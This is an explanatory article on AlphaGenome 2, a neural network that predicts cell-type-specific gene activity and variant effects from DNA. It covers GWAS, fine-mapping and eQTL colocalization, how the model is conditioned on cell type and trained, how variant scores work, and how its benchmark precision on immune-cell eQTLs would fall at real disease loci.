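# AlphaGenome 2 and the search for the cells in which disease variants act

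## Why it is hard to tell in which cells a disease variant acts

AlphaGenome 2 is a neural network that predicts from DNA sequence how active genes are in a chosen kind of cell, and how a change in the sequence would alter that activity. Google DeepMind released it on 11 November 2026. It addresses a problem in the genetics of common diseases such as Crohn's disease, diabetes and Alzheimer's. Geneticists have found many places in the genome where people with such a disease tend to differ from people without it, but for most of these places nobody yet knows what the difference does or in which of the body's hundreds of cell types it acts.

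Nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA, about three billion letters long. A neuron and a liver cell differ because they use different genes. A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, and gene expression is the amount of RNA the cell makes from it. Less than 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. The rest is non-coding DNA, and some of it controls when and where genes are active. An enhancer is a stretch of non-coding DNA that raises the activity of a gene, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of letters away. It works only when proteins called transcription factors bind to it, which they can generally do only where the DNA is open. Cells pack most of their DNA tightly, and chromatin accessibility measures how open a stretch is. Each cell type has its own mix of transcription factors and its own set of open enhancers.

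### What a genome-wide association study finds

A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter. People have two copies of most chromosomes, so each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers compare the genomes of many thousands of people. For each of millions of variants, they fit a regression to see whether disease risk rises or falls with the number of copies, adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. At the usual standard of evidence, so many tests would produce tens of thousands of false hits by chance. Geneticists therefore accept only associations with p-values below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ (Wang and Huang, 2022, *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*). A region of the genome that contains such an association is called a locus. The GWAS Catalog,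 the main public database of these results, had passed one million curated associations by November 2025 (GWAS Catalog, 2025, *Changes to associations tsv download file*).

About 90% of the variants that GWAS tie to a trait lie in non-coding DNA (Mostafavi, Spence and colleagues, 2022, *Limited overlap of eQTLs and GWAS hits due to systematic differences*). The signals concentrate in DNA that is open in the cell types relevant to the disease, so the amount of non-coding DNA alone does not explain this. Natural selection probably contributes too, because GWAS mostly test common variants. A variant that breaks a protein does so in every cell that makes the protein, so it often does serious harm and stays rare. But a variant that slightly changes a gene's output in one cell type can do little enough harm to become common.

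The gene *BIN1* is a good example of how much the cell type matters. One of the strongest genetic signals for Alzheimer's disease lies in an enhancer near it. The review *Cell type-specific functions of Alzheimer's disease endocytic risk genes* describes an experiment in which Nott and colleagues deleted this enhancer in human stem cells and grew several kinds of brain cell from them. *BIN1* expression fell drastically in microglia, the brain's immune cells, but not in neurons or in astrocytes, which support the neurons. A person who inherits the risk variant has it in all three cell types. The experiment is strong evidence about where the enhancer works, but weaker evidence about what the variant does, because the variant changes only one letter of the enhancer and the experiment removed all of it.

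### Four questions at every locus

To explain a locus, researchers need to know which variant causes the effect, which gene it acts on, whether it raises or lowers that gene's activity, and in which cells. The direction of the effect is important for drug development. Jeong and Bulyk (2025), in *Chromatin accessibility variation provides insights into missing regulation underlying immune-mediated diseases*, found that higher expression of *IL6R*, the gene for a receptor that carries inflammatory signals, is associated with a higher risk of Crohn's disease. Consistent with this, tocilizumab, a drug that blocks the receptor, has shown some efficacy in Crohn's patients. If higher expression had been associated with lower risk, the genetics would have been a reason not to block the receptor.

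Finding the variant is difficult because parents pass on DNA in long blocks, so people tend to inherit neighboring variants together. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium and measure it as the correlation between two variants. Hundreds or thousands of harmless variants near a single causal one can therefore be statistically linked to the disease. The strongest signal may also come from a harmless variant. Wang and Huang simulated 300 people and a locus with two causal variants and a harmless one that correlated with both. The harmless variant had the largest apparent effect, at 7.8, compared with 5.8 and 5.3 for the causal variants.

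Fine-mapping is the statistical attempt to undo this. It gives each variant at a locus a probability of being causal. The calculation starts from a Bayes factor for each variant, which is how many times more probable the data are if that variant is causal than if none is. Suppose that exactly one of three variants, A, B and C, is causal, that all three are equally likely beforehand, and that their Bayes factors are 60, 30 and 10. The probability for each variant is its own Bayes factor divided by the sum of all three:

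- A: 60 / (60 + 30 + 10) = 0.6
- B: 30 / 100 = 0.3
- C: 10 / 100 = 0.1

Geneticists often report a credible set, the smallest group of variants whose probabilities add up to a chosen level. Here the 90% credible set contains A and B, and the 95% set also contains C.

The starting odds need not be equal. If C lies in an enhancer that is open in a relevant cell type, and A and B lie in DNA with no known function, a geneticist might judge C six times as likely as either of the others before looking at the GWAS. Multiplying each Bayes factor by its starting weight gives 60, 30 and 60, and dividing by the new sum of 150 gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. C is now as probable as A, although the GWAS data are the same. Information about what DNA does in each cell type can therefore make fine-mapping more or less accurate, depending on how good that information is.

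At a real locus, several variants may be causal at once. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of *n* variants, so programs such as FINEMAP search only the more plausible ones. If two variants always occur together in the people under study, they get identical Bayes factors however large the study is. Data from a population in which they sometimes occur apart can help distinguish them.

### From the variant to the gene

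Even if researchers were certain which variant was responsible, they still wouldn't know which gene it affects, whether it raises or lowers that gene's expression, or in which cells it acts. The usual next step is to look for an expression quantitative trait locus (eQTL), a variant that correlates with the expression of a gene. The method resembles a GWAS, but it tests for association with the amount of RNA instead of with a disease. Researchers take the same tissue from several hundred people, measure the RNA from each gene, and test whether it rises or falls with the number of copies of each variant. Each hit links a variant to a gene in that tissue and gives the direction of the association.

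Linkage disequilibrium also makes it hard to tell whether a disease signal and an eQTL at the same locus come from one variant or from two nearby variants. Researchers therefore run a colocalization test, which compares the hypothesis of one shared causal variant with that of two separate ones.

Many GWAS loci do not colocalize with an eQTL, although most should if most disease variants work by changing gene expression. Mostafavi and colleagues report that in GTEx, a project that measured gene expression in dozens of tissues from deceased donors, 43% of GWAS hits colocalized with an eQTL, and the median across traits was only 21%. More data have raised these shares, but many loci still have no match. In *Design and interpretation of eQTL-GWAS colocalisation studies*, Reales, Pullin and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million colocalization tests from a public resource and found a match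 for 50.5% of loci, with a median of 33% per trait. They then compared 14 GWAS of immune-mediated diseases with 101 eQTL datasets from blood cells and found a match for only 34% of 832 GWAS signals.

Nobody knows the right gene at most of these loci, so a missing match is hard to interpret. Connally, Nazeen and colleagues (2022), in *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function*, avoided this problem by starting from 220 pairs of a gene and a trait in which changes to the protein had already shown that the gene matters for the trait. Of these genes, 147 lay within a million letters of a GWAS signal for the trait, and 134 of the 147 had an eQTL in a relevant tissue. But at least one of three colocalization methods matched the eQTL with the GWAS signal for only 18 genes, 8% of the original 220. Using information from other tissues added four more genes. A poor choice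 of tissue is therefore unlikely to explain the missing matches, but measurements of whole tissues can still miss effects that occur only in some of their cells.

A match can also leave it unclear which gene the variant affects. In the larger dataset of Reales and colleagues, 47% of the GWAS signals with a match colocalized with two or more genes, probably often because one enhancer regulates several neighboring genes. At one locus for multiple sclerosis, they found matches in B cells for both *CD37* and *DKKL1*. An earlier study had nominated *DKKL1* from protein data that did not include *CD37*, and another had chosen a third gene, *TEAD2*.

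### Missing cell types and missing donors

One explanation for the gap is that researchers have looked in the wrong cells. A piece of gut mixes many cell types, and an effect in a rare one can be lost in the average. Single-cell RNA sequencing avoids this by measuring gene expression in individual cells. In *Cell-type-resolved genetic variation shapes inflammatory bowel disease risk*, Alegbe, Harris and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2.2 million cells from the blood and gut of 421 people. They looked for eQTLs in each of 86 cell types, in nine broader groups, and in all the cells pooled together. About 29% of the eQTLs appeared only in the analysis of individual cell types. These were a median of 200,000 letters from the start of their gene, compared with 52,000 for the eQTLs in pooled cells. They were also more often in enhancers, where GWAS signals tend to lie too. The team found matches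 between eQTLs and disease signals at 180 of 321 known loci for inflammatory bowel disease. For 74 of those 180, the public resource they used for comparison had no candidate gene from earlier colocalization.

A cell's state can matter as well as its type. A state is a temporary condition, such as whether a T cell is activated or resting. Alegbe and colleagues found 764 genes for which a variant's effect on expression changed with gut inflammation. But only two of the 180 loci were matched solely through effects that depend on inflammation or another trait of the donor.

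Searches in other kinds of cells have also added little. *Missing regulatory effects on complex traits* (Lee and Mostafavi, 2025) discusses a study by Arthur and colleagues of stem cells and young heart and pancreas cells, which resemble cells in early development. The study matched 540 of 5,192 GWAS loci to effects on chromatin or expression, but only 13 of the 540 involved eQTLs specific to these early cells.

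Mostafavi and colleagues argue that eQTL studies would miss some disease variants even in the right cells. They compared 22,119 GWAS hits with 118,996 eQTLs and found that the eQTLs clustered near the starts of genes, while the GWAS hits lay farther away. Genes that tolerate damage poorly made up 26% of the genes nearest to GWAS hits, but only 12% of those nearest to eQTLs. Natural selection can produce this pattern. Suppose that one variant changes the expression of a minor gene by 0.5 units, and each unit shifts the risk of disease by 0.1. Another variant changes the expression of an important gene by 0.05 units, and each unit shifts the risk by 1. Both variants shift the risk by 0.05, so at equal frequency a GWAS detects them equally well. But an eQTL study needs roughly a hundred times as many donors to detect the second variant, because its effect on expression is a tenth the size. Selection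 keeps variants with large effects on important genes rare, so the common variants near those genes tend to have small effects that eQTL studies miss.

The two explanations are compatible, and Jeong and Bulyk found support for both. In a laboratory line of B cells, they started with variants that alter chromatin accessibility, whose effects are easier to detect at a distance from the gene. Many disease loci matched such a variant but no eQTL in the same cells. The researchers found some of the missing eQTLs by pooling expression data from more than a thousand people, and others by examining more types of immune cell.

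Closing the gap by measurement therefore requires data from many cell types and many donors at once. Single-cell atlases, which chart the cells of whole organs or organisms, cover many cell types, but Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues point out in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that they typically sample too few donors. An atlas may hold 100,000 cells from ten people, but all the cells from one person carry essentially the same DNA, so the atlas provides only ten independent observations of a variant's effect. A version of the variant with a frequency of 10% would appear on about two of the ten people's twenty copies of the relevant chromosome, far too few to separate its effect from everything else that differs between people.

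Because of cost, studies must compromise between sampling many people and measuring gene expression in specific cell types. The largest dataset that Reales and colleagues used, with more than 30,000 whole-blood samples, yielded more colocalizing genes than any other. Yet of the immune-disease signals that colocalized, 48% did so only in sorted or single cells and 15% only in whole blood. The single-cell cohorts were much smaller. Even TenK10K, a newer cohort that aims to include 10,000 people, had data from 1,925 at the time of their study.

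### What experiments can and cannot settle

Larger eQTL cohorts will find more effects, but they still have the weaknesses of any correlational study. They do not cleanly separate a causal variant from nearby variants, and they have little power to detect the effects of rare variants. They also depend on tissue that people can give, and living brain tissue is much harder to collect from a thousand volunteers than blood.

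An experiment that changes the DNA avoids the problem of linkage disequilibrium, because the researcher decides which letter differs. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers make thousands of short pieces of DNA, each with one version or the other of a variant, and attach them to a reporter gene. They put the pieces into cells and compare how much reporter RNA the two versions produce. The method is fast, but in its usual form it tests each piece outside its native chromatin. A piece may therefore drive the reporter in a cell where the same stretch of the genome is closed. The assay also does not show which natural gene the variant affects.

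Genome editing lets researchers test DNA in its normal place in the genome. They can delete an enhancer, as in the *BIN1* experiment, or change a single letter with a base editor, and then measure the expression of nearby genes. This is the most direct of the four tests, provided the cells resemble those in which the disease develops. It is also slow. Gayoso and colleagues note that it can be used at only a limited set of loci, in cell types that tolerate the procedure, and many of the relevant cells are hard to grow or keep in the right state.

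Predicting a variant's effect from the DNA sequence would not require carriers of the variant or edited cells. Reales and colleagues suggest that as models such as AlphaGenome become more accurate, it may be possible to infer eQTLs for a particular context from a manageable number of samples.

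## How AlphaGenome 2 predicts a variant's effect in a chosen cell type

A sequence-to-function model is a neural network that predicts laboratory measurements from DNA sequence. Training adjusts the network's many weights until its predictions come close to real measurements. Researchers can then estimate a variant's effect by running the model on the sequence with and without the variant and comparing the predictions. AlphaGenome 2 makes predictions for one tissue, cell type or cell state at a time, whereas AlphaGenome 1, which Google DeepMind released in June 2025, makes them for hundreds of tissues and cell types at once.

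### AlphaGenome 1 and its fixed list of predictions

AlphaGenome 1 takes about a million letters of human or mouse DNA as input. For a human sequence, it predicts 5,930 tracks, each a series of values along the DNA for one kind of measurement in one tissue or cell type, such as how open each position is in T cells. The tracks cover 11 kinds of output, including gene expression, chromatin accessibility and the binding of transcription factors. The training data came from large public projects such as ENCODE and GTEx, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

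The long window lets the network account for distant enhancers. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues note in *AlphaGenome* that 465 of 471 validated enhancer-gene pairs fall within a million letters. Earlier models had to sacrifice either length or detail. SpliceAI, which predicts how cells cut and rejoin RNA, makes a prediction for every letter but takes in at most about 10,000 letters. Borzoi takes in about 500,000 but makes only one prediction for every 32.

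AlphaGenome 1 has three parts that process the DNA in turn. The encoder detects short local patterns, such as transcription factor binding sites, and condenses the million positions into a much shorter series. A set of transformer layers then combines information from distant positions, so that an enhancer can influence the prediction for a gene far away. Finally, the decoder expands the series again, to single-letter resolution where the measurement requires it. Engineers call this design a U-Net. The network produces an embedding for each position, a list of numbers that summarizes the sequence around it.

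Most tracks are then simple weighted sums of these numbers. In simplified form, the prediction for track *k* at position *i* is

prediction = *w*ₖ · *h*ᵢ + *b*ₖ

where *h*ᵢ is the embedding of the position, and *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are weights that belong to the track. All the tracks share the same *h*ᵢ. Whatever distinguishes a B cell from a T cell must therefore come from the weights in this last step.

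Google DeepMind's *Quick start* tutorial uses a variant on chromosome 22 that affects gene expression in the colon. A single request returns 24,679 scores, one for each of 37 nearby genes in each of 667 RNA tracks.

### Why closely related cell types blur together

AlphaGenome 1 matched or beat the best competing models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects, according to the abstract of its published paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. It also improved on Borzoi by 17.4% in predicting how a gene's expression differs between cell types. But Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that these differences remained much harder to predict than the overall level of expression.

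AlphaGenome 1 learned mostly from bulk measurements, which pool many cells from whole tissues or laboratory-grown cell lines. If a variant halves a gene's expression in a cell type that supplies 5% of the gene's RNA in a tissue, the tissue's total falls by only 2.5%. A model trained on such totals therefore gets little information about what is particular to the rare cell type.

The model's design also contributes to its difficulty in distinguishing similar cell types. If two kinds of T cell each have 10,000 open stretches of DNA and share 9,800 of them, a network can make identical predictions for both kinds and still be right about the shared stretches. Learning to predict the others correctly would reduce the total error only slightly, yet a variant that acts in only one kind of T cell may well lie in one of them. Park (2026), *AlphaGenome 2 출시*, a Korean summary of DeepMind's technical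 report and announcement, attributes the difficulty to predicting thousands of tracks in parallel, which spreads the model's capacity thinly.

The list of tracks is also fixed. To get predictions for a cell type not on the list, researchers have to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data.

AlphaGenome 2 uses more single-cell data and takes the cell type as an input, two ideas that already existed in 2026. Gayoso and colleagues cite several earlier models of each kind, but say that neither approach alone had been shown to improve substantially on Borzoi or AlphaGenome 1. Besides combining the two, AlphaGenome 2 changes where information about the cell type enters the network.

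### Turning a cell type into numbers

AlphaGenome 2 has the same million-letter window as the original AlphaGenome and a similar U-shaped network. It accepts shorter stretches, down to 16,384 letters, but in its *FAQs*, Google DeepMind recommends the full window for the best accuracy. The main change is an additional input, the condition, which specifies the tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state the user wants a prediction for.

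DeepMind provides a catalog of reference conditions. Each has an identifier from an ontology, a standard vocabulary that biologists use so that a term means the same thing in every laboratory. For example, T cells are CL:0000084 and lung is UBERON:0002048. Some conditions combine a tissue with a cell type.

The model stores an embedding of 256 numbers for each reference condition. Training adjusts these numbers along with the network's weights, so they come to encode whatever helps predict the measurements made in that condition. The model adds a second set of numbers for the species. Researchers can also supply their own single-cell data, and a separate network, the cell encoder, computes an embedding from it.

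The embedding then alters the processing of the DNA through adaptive normalization layers. At every position along the sequence, the network holds many internal values, called channels. Ordinary normalization keeps these values within a stable range. AlphaGenome 2 follows it with a further step, which Park describes in detail:

new value = scale × old value + offset

The network uses the condition's embedding to compute a scale and an offset for each channel. These values are the same at every DNA position but can differ between conditions. This technique is called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM).

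Suppose one channel responds to the binding site of a transcription factor that is common in macrophages and rare in T cells. The site produces a value of 2 in this channel. The channel's scale is 0.9 in macrophages and 0.1 in T cells, and its offset is zero in both. The later layers then receive 1.8 for macrophages and 0.2 for T cells from the same DNA. The channels of a real network are rarely this easy to interpret, and the effect of a condition is spread over many of them.

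At the start of training, the scale is about 0.76 for every channel in every condition, and the offset is nearly zero. The network therefore processes all cell types alike at first, and training introduces differences only where they reduce the error.

### Early and late conditioning

A simpler design would introduce the cell type only near the end of the network. The encoder and transformer would then have to produce one description of the sequence for all cell types. The encoder condenses the sequence heavily, so details that matter in only a few cell types may be lost. The transformer would also have to relate enhancers to genes without information about which enhancers are active.

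AlphaGenome 2 applies the condition after normalization in every block of the encoder, the transformer and the decoder. In the invented example, the signal from the binding site is already weak in T cells when it reaches the transformer, so it has little influence on the prediction for a distant gene. In macrophages, the same signal arrives at almost full strength.

A sufficiently rich shared description could in principle preserve everything the later layers need, so DeepMind tested this argument by comparing versions of the model that received the condition in different places. Park reports that supplying it only to the output layers or the decoder gave almost no improvement over a model without conditions. Most of the gain came from supplying it to the transformer and the encoder. This suggests that earlier conditional models may have performed poorly because they received the cell type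 too late in the network.

Because of early conditioning, AlphaGenome 2 has to process a sequence again for each condition, whereas AlphaGenome 1 processes it once and derives all its tracks from the result. Comparing a variant's effect in 200 cell types takes 400 predictions with AlphaGenome 2, one for each version of the sequence in each cell type, but only two with AlphaGenome 1. The software can handle many conditions as a batch, but Google DeepMind still recommends AlphaGenome 1 to users who want to score a variant in all tissues and cell types at once.

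### What the model predicts and what it learns from

In AlphaGenome 2, the final layers correspond to kinds of measurement, and the condition specifies the cells. The model can therefore predict a measurement that nobody has made in a given cell type, and the software labels such predictions as imputed. The table uses Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* to show the number of human tracks for the main kinds of measurement. The counts for AlphaGenome 2 include only tracks with real training data.

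| Measurement | AlphaGenome 1 | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression, bulk RNA sequencing | 667 | 738 |
| Gene expression, single-cell | none | 5,028 |
| Chromatin accessibility, bulk | 472 | 564 |
| Chromatin accessibility, single-cell | none | 731 |
| Chemical marks on histones, the proteins that package DNA | 1,116 | 1,183 |
| Binding of transcription factors | 1,617 | 1,709 |
| DNA methylation | none | 190 |
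| Contacts between distant stretches of DNA | 28 | 73 |

Most of the new tracks come from single cells, as the bulk data grew only modestly. Single-cell expression data cover 1,943 kinds of human sample, compared with 306 for bulk RNA sequencing. Both models also predict splicing, in which cells cut sections out of RNA and join the rest. AlphaGenome 1 gives the same splice-site probability for every cell type, while AlphaGenome 2 gives a separate one for each condition.

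The model receives the single-cell data as pseudobulks. A single cell yields so little RNA that many of its active genes go undetected. To reduce this noise, researchers add up the measurements from cells of the same type. The total resembles a bulk measurement of a pure sample. Gayoso and colleagues count 3,977 new pseudobulk tracks from 36 human and mouse studies. The table has a higher number for humans alone, probably because DeepMind's documentation lists gene-expression tracks separately for each DNA strand.

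Pseudobulks depend on the labels the original researchers gave their cells. If a study put resting and activated T cells under one label, the track is an average of the two, and the model cannot learn the difference from it. Pseudobulks therefore reduce the averaging that occurs with whole tissues but do not eliminate it.

DeepMind also added data on DNA methylation in 185 human conditions. Methylation is a small chemical tag on DNA, found mostly where the letter C precedes a G. Its pattern differs between cell types, and active enhancers tend to have little of it.

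All these measurements are matched to the human and mouse reference genomes, the standard sequences to which researchers compare individual genomes. The model learns from differences between places in the genome, not from pairs of people who differ at a variant. If thousands of stretches that contain a certain binding site are open in macrophages, and similar stretches without it are closed, the model can learn to associate the site with open DNA. It can then predict that a variant that destroys the site will close the surrounding DNA.

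This way of learning avoids the problem of linkage disequilibrium, because training never uses the correlation between neighboring variants in a population. It also works for a variant that only one person carries. But the model has to infer the effect of a single letter from sequences that differ in many other ways, so it may associate the wrong feature with the measurement. A model that predicts well on the reference genome may therefore predict the effects of variants poorly.

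### Eight teachers and one student

DeepMind trained AlphaGenome 2 in four stages. The first three produce the model that makes predictions for reference conditions, and the fourth adds the cell encoder.

In the first stage, pre-training, DeepMind trained eight copies of the network on the measurements from all the reference conditions. The copies had the same design but started from different random weights, so their predictions differed somewhat.

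In the second stage, DeepMind froze most of each network and continued to train only the embeddings of the reference conditions and the layers through which they act. This let the adjustments for each cell type improve without changing what the network had learned about DNA sequence in general.

In the third stage, distillation, DeepMind trained a single new network, the student, to reproduce the eight refined models' average prediction. The training sequences contained random mutations. No laboratory has measured what these mutated sequences do, so the student learned from the average prediction of the eight models, its teachers, instead of from measurements.

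Averaging helps because the teachers make partly different mistakes. If their errors were independent and equal in size, the average's error would be 1/√8, or about 35%, of a single teacher's. But all eight learned from the same data with the same design, and averaging does not remove the mistakes they share, so the student can learn those too.

The mutations used in distillation prepare the student to score variants, which can differ from the reference sequence by as little as one letter. A network trained only on the reference can respond erratically to such changes. The student also takes less computation to run than eight separate models. DeepMind had used the same approach for AlphaGenome 1, whose student scores a variant in less than a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, according to Avsec and colleagues.

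### From two predictions to a score

A prediction over a million letters contains far more detail than a geneticist can compare by eye. The software therefore reduces it to a score. In Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, the procedure for a change of a single letter is as follows:

1. Predict the measurement for the reference sequence and for the alternate sequence, which contains the other letter. Both predictions use the same condition.
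2. Keep only the part of each prediction that matters for the measurement. For bulk gene expression, this is the gene's exons, the parts that remain in the finished RNA. For bulk chromatin accessibility, it is a window of 501 letters around the variant, and for single-cell accessibility a window of 1,201.
3. Summarize each of the two remaining parts as one number, such as a sum or an average.
4. Calculate the difference between the two numbers, usually on a logarithmic scale.

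For insertions and deletions, the software first lines up the two predictions so that it compares matching positions. For single-cell gene expression, the model predicts one value per gene, in counts per million, so no averaging is needed. To compare cell types, the user repeats the procedure with other conditions.

The score for gene expression is a log fold change:

score = log(ALT + 0.001) − log(REF + 0.001)

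REF and ALT are the predicted expression with the reference letter and with the alternate letter. The constant 0.001 prevents the software from taking the logarithm of zero. A positive score means the alternate letter raises expression. For chromatin accessibility, the software uses base-2 logarithms and adds 1 to each sum instead of 0.001.

Here is an invented example. With the reference letter, a gene has a predicted expression of 10 in both macrophages and T cells. With the alternate letter, it has 14 in macrophages and 10.2 in T cells. In logarithms to base 2, where a score of 1 means a doubling, the results are:

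- Macrophages: log₂(14 / 10) = 0.49, an increase of 40%
- T cells: log₂(10.2 / 10) = 0.03, an increase of 2%

The constant is too small to matter here. With natural logarithms the scores would be 0.34 and 0.02, but the ranking would be the same.

The alternate letter is the one that differs from the reference genome, and it may raise or lower the risk of disease. Researchers therefore have to check which letter the GWAS associates with higher risk. If it is the reference letter, a positive score means that the riskier letter goes with lower expression of this gene in macrophages. Scores for splicing and for contacts between stretches of DNA have no sign and give only the size of a change.

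### What a ranking of cell types means

In the example, macrophages rank above T cells because the model predicts a larger proportional change in the expression of one gene in macrophages. The ranking does not measure how likely macrophages are to be involved in the disease compared with T cells.

Proportional changes can also be misleading when a gene is almost inactive. Suppose the same variant changes the gene's predicted expression in neurons from 0.01 to 0.02. The score is log₂(0.021 / 0.011) = 0.93, so neurons rank first, although they make hardly any RNA from the gene. DeepMind also provides a second kind of score, the higher of the two predicted levels, which is 14 in macrophages and 0.02 in neurons. A geneticist who uses both scores would probably disregard the neurons.

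Small differences between cell types also deserve caution. Google DeepMind's tutorial *Scoring and visualizing a single variant* uses AlphaGenome 1 to score the same variant on chromosome 22 in several cell types. The scores for chromatin accessibility are −0.10 in T cells, −0.03 in natural killer cells, −0.01 in motor neurons and +0.03 in B cells. Some cell type will rank first in any such list, even if the variant does nothing and the differences are only model errors. AlphaGenome 1 also shows how each score compares with those of common variants, but AlphaGenome 2 reports only the raw score.

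Comparing cell types is most informative when the predicted effect is much larger in one cell type than in the rest, the gene is active there, and other measurements agree with the prediction. If the model predicts that the alternate letter opens an enhancer in macrophages and raises the expression of a nearby gene in the same cells, the two predictions together suggest a mechanism. Both come from the same network, though, so they may share an error and are not independent evidence.

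Even a correct prediction of a molecular change would not identify a cause of disease. Many variants change a gene's expression without any noticeable effect on health. To contribute to disease, a variant must affect a gene that influences the disease, in the cells where the gene has that influence. As the comparison by Mostafavi and colleagues shows, a small change in an important gene can matter as much as a large one in a minor gene, so a score's size is a poor measure of risk. The model also predicts only what happens in the DNA within its window. If macrophages with more of the gene's product activate T cells, the prediction does not include the effect on the T cells.

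The model can score each variant at a locus separately, which avoids confusion from linkage disequilibrium, but it may predict that several of them affect different genes or act in different cells. The GWAS is still needed to show which are associated with the disease. Researchers can combine the two by using the model's scores to set the starting odds in fine-mapping, just as knowledge of an enhancer raised the probability of variant C in the earlier example. They can then edit the most probable variant in macrophages and measure the gene's expression. That experiment tests the predicted molecular effect, but researchers must also study what the gene does in macrophages to connect the effect to the disease.

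## Benchmark evidence from 28 types of immune cell

DeepMind's main test of whether AlphaGenome 2 can find causal variants in particular cell types uses blood-cell eQTLs from TenK10K, a cohort that aims to include 10,000 people. At a threshold where 90% of its picks were correct, the model found 30% of the variants that probably change gene expression. A version of AlphaGenome 1 fine-tuned on single-cell data found 16%.

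### How TenK10K found its eQTLs

The first phase of TenK10K combined whole-genome sequences from 1,925 people with single-cell RNA sequencing of more than five million of their blood cells. The researchers divided the cells into 28 immune types, including kinds of T cell, B cell and monocyte. That is about 2,600 cells per person, or an average of fewer than 100 per type, though the number varies widely between common and rare types.

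*Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* describes two ways to find eQTLs in sparse single-cell data. Researchers can make a pseudobulk for each person and cell type, or they can model every cell separately, which preserves differences between cells but takes more computation.

TenK10K used the second method, with a program called SAIGE-QTL. It treats each cell's RNA count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard description of how often rare events occur. In simplified form, the model for one gene and one variant is

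log(expected count) = *a* + *β* × copies + other factors + donor effect

where *a* is a baseline and *β* is the variant's effect. If *β* is 0.2, each copy multiplies the expected count by e^0.2, or about 1.22, so a cell with one copy makes 22% more RNA from the gene than a cell with none. The donor effect allows for the resemblance between cells from the same person. Without it, the program would treat 2,600 cells from one person as 2,600 independent observations.

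The researchers found probable regulatory variants for 83% of the 21,404 genes they tested. A companion study, *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases*, used 154,932 eQTLs from this work, all involving common variants.

About half of the effects appeared in only one or a few of the 28 cell types. Some of them may occur more widely, because eQTL studies have less power in rare cell types, as *Charting immune variation through genetics and single-cell genomics* points out. If a variant has the same effect in two cell types, but the study has 500 cells per person from one and ten from the other, the effect may be detectable only in the first.

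### Turning eQTLs into a test

Because of linkage disequilibrium, a list of eQTLs can include variants that are not causal. To build a test, researchers therefore usually select variants that fine-mapping gives a high probability of being causal, often above 90%. The controls are typically variants near the same genes with a probability close to zero. The model scores each variant for its effect on the gene, and it does well if the likely causal variants get larger scores than the controls.

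AlphaGenome 2 had no opportunity to memorize the answers, because it learned from reference genomes and not from genetic differences between donors.

The benchmark's labels are less certain than results from a genome-editing experiment. If the variants labeled causal had an average probability of 95% of being causal, about 50 in every 1,000 would be mislabeled. A model that correctly gave those 50 low scores would be penalized.

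Fine-mapping also favors variants that have large effects and few correlated neighbors, because it can give a variant a high probability only if the data clearly separate it from nearby variants. A test built from fine-mapped variants therefore contains few with small effects. If many disease variants have small effects, as Mostafavi and colleagues argue, AlphaGenome 2 may find a smaller share of them than the 30% it found in this test.

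### What the model found and what it missed

Precision is the share of a model's picks that are correct. Recall is the share of all causal variants that the model picks. Raising the threshold for a pick usually increases precision and lowers recall, so comparing two models requires holding one measure fixed. Gayoso and colleagues fixed precision at 90% and reported that recall doubled, though the increase was slightly smaller than that, from 16% to 30%.

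With 1,000 causal variants, the results would be:

| Model | Causal variants found | False alarms | Causal variants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome 1, fine-tuned on single-cell data | 160 | about 18 | 840 |
| AlphaGenome 2 | 300 | about 33 | 700 |

The false alarms follow from the definition of precision: 300 correct picks are 90% of 333.

This is a demanding comparison because the older model was also fine-tuned on single-cell data. Access to such data therefore cannot be the only reason for the improvement. Early conditioning probably contributed, but the two models also differ in their training sets and other parts of their design.

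On a second measure, AlphaGenome 2 scored 43% and the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 scored 23%. Two press accounts indicate that this measure concerns the direction of an effect. Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) refers to "directional gene effects". 文婷 (2026), in *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点*, describes the ability to judge whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. In Russian, Лищук's *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2* (2026) has "direct effects of genes" instead, probably a mistranslation of "directional".

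The 43% is probably the share of causal variants for which the model could predict the direction at some fixed level of reliability, much as the 30% is the share it could find at a fixed precision. It is unlikely to be the share of all causal variants whose direction the model got right, because random guessing would get about half of them right. If the first reading is correct, the model could not give a sufficiently reliable direction for 57% of the variants, which is a serious limitation for someone choosing between a drug that blocks a protein and one that boosts it.

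### Why precision may be lower at a disease locus

Precision depends on how many harmless variants the model has to reject. Suppose that DeepMind's test had one control for each causal variant. The 33 false alarms would then have come from 1,000 controls, so 3.3% of the controls passed the threshold. Now suppose that researchers apply the same threshold to GWAS loci with 20 harmless variants for each causal one. For 1,000 causal variants there are 20,000 harmless ones, and 3.3% of those is 667. The model still finds 300 causal variants, so its precision is

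300 / (300 + 667) = 31%

More than two thirds of AlphaGenome 2's picks would be harmless. The fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1's precision would also drop to 31%, with 160 correct picks and 356 false alarms. AlphaGenome 2 would still have higher recall, but researchers would have to follow up many more harmless variants than the benchmark suggests.

If the test had more controls, a model would have to let through a smaller share of them to reach 90% precision, and its precision would then fall less at a crowded locus. The table assumes a recall of 30% throughout.

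| Controls per causal variant in the test | Share of controls that pass | Precision with 20 harmless variants per causal one | Precision with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 31% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 82% | 47% |
| 20 | 0.17% | 90% | 64% |

These figures also hold only if harmless variants at a disease locus pass as often as the controls did. They may pass more often, because some lie in the same enhancer as the causal variant, where the model is more likely to predict an effect. Others may change a gene's expression without contributing to the disease, so even a correct prediction would point to the wrong variant.

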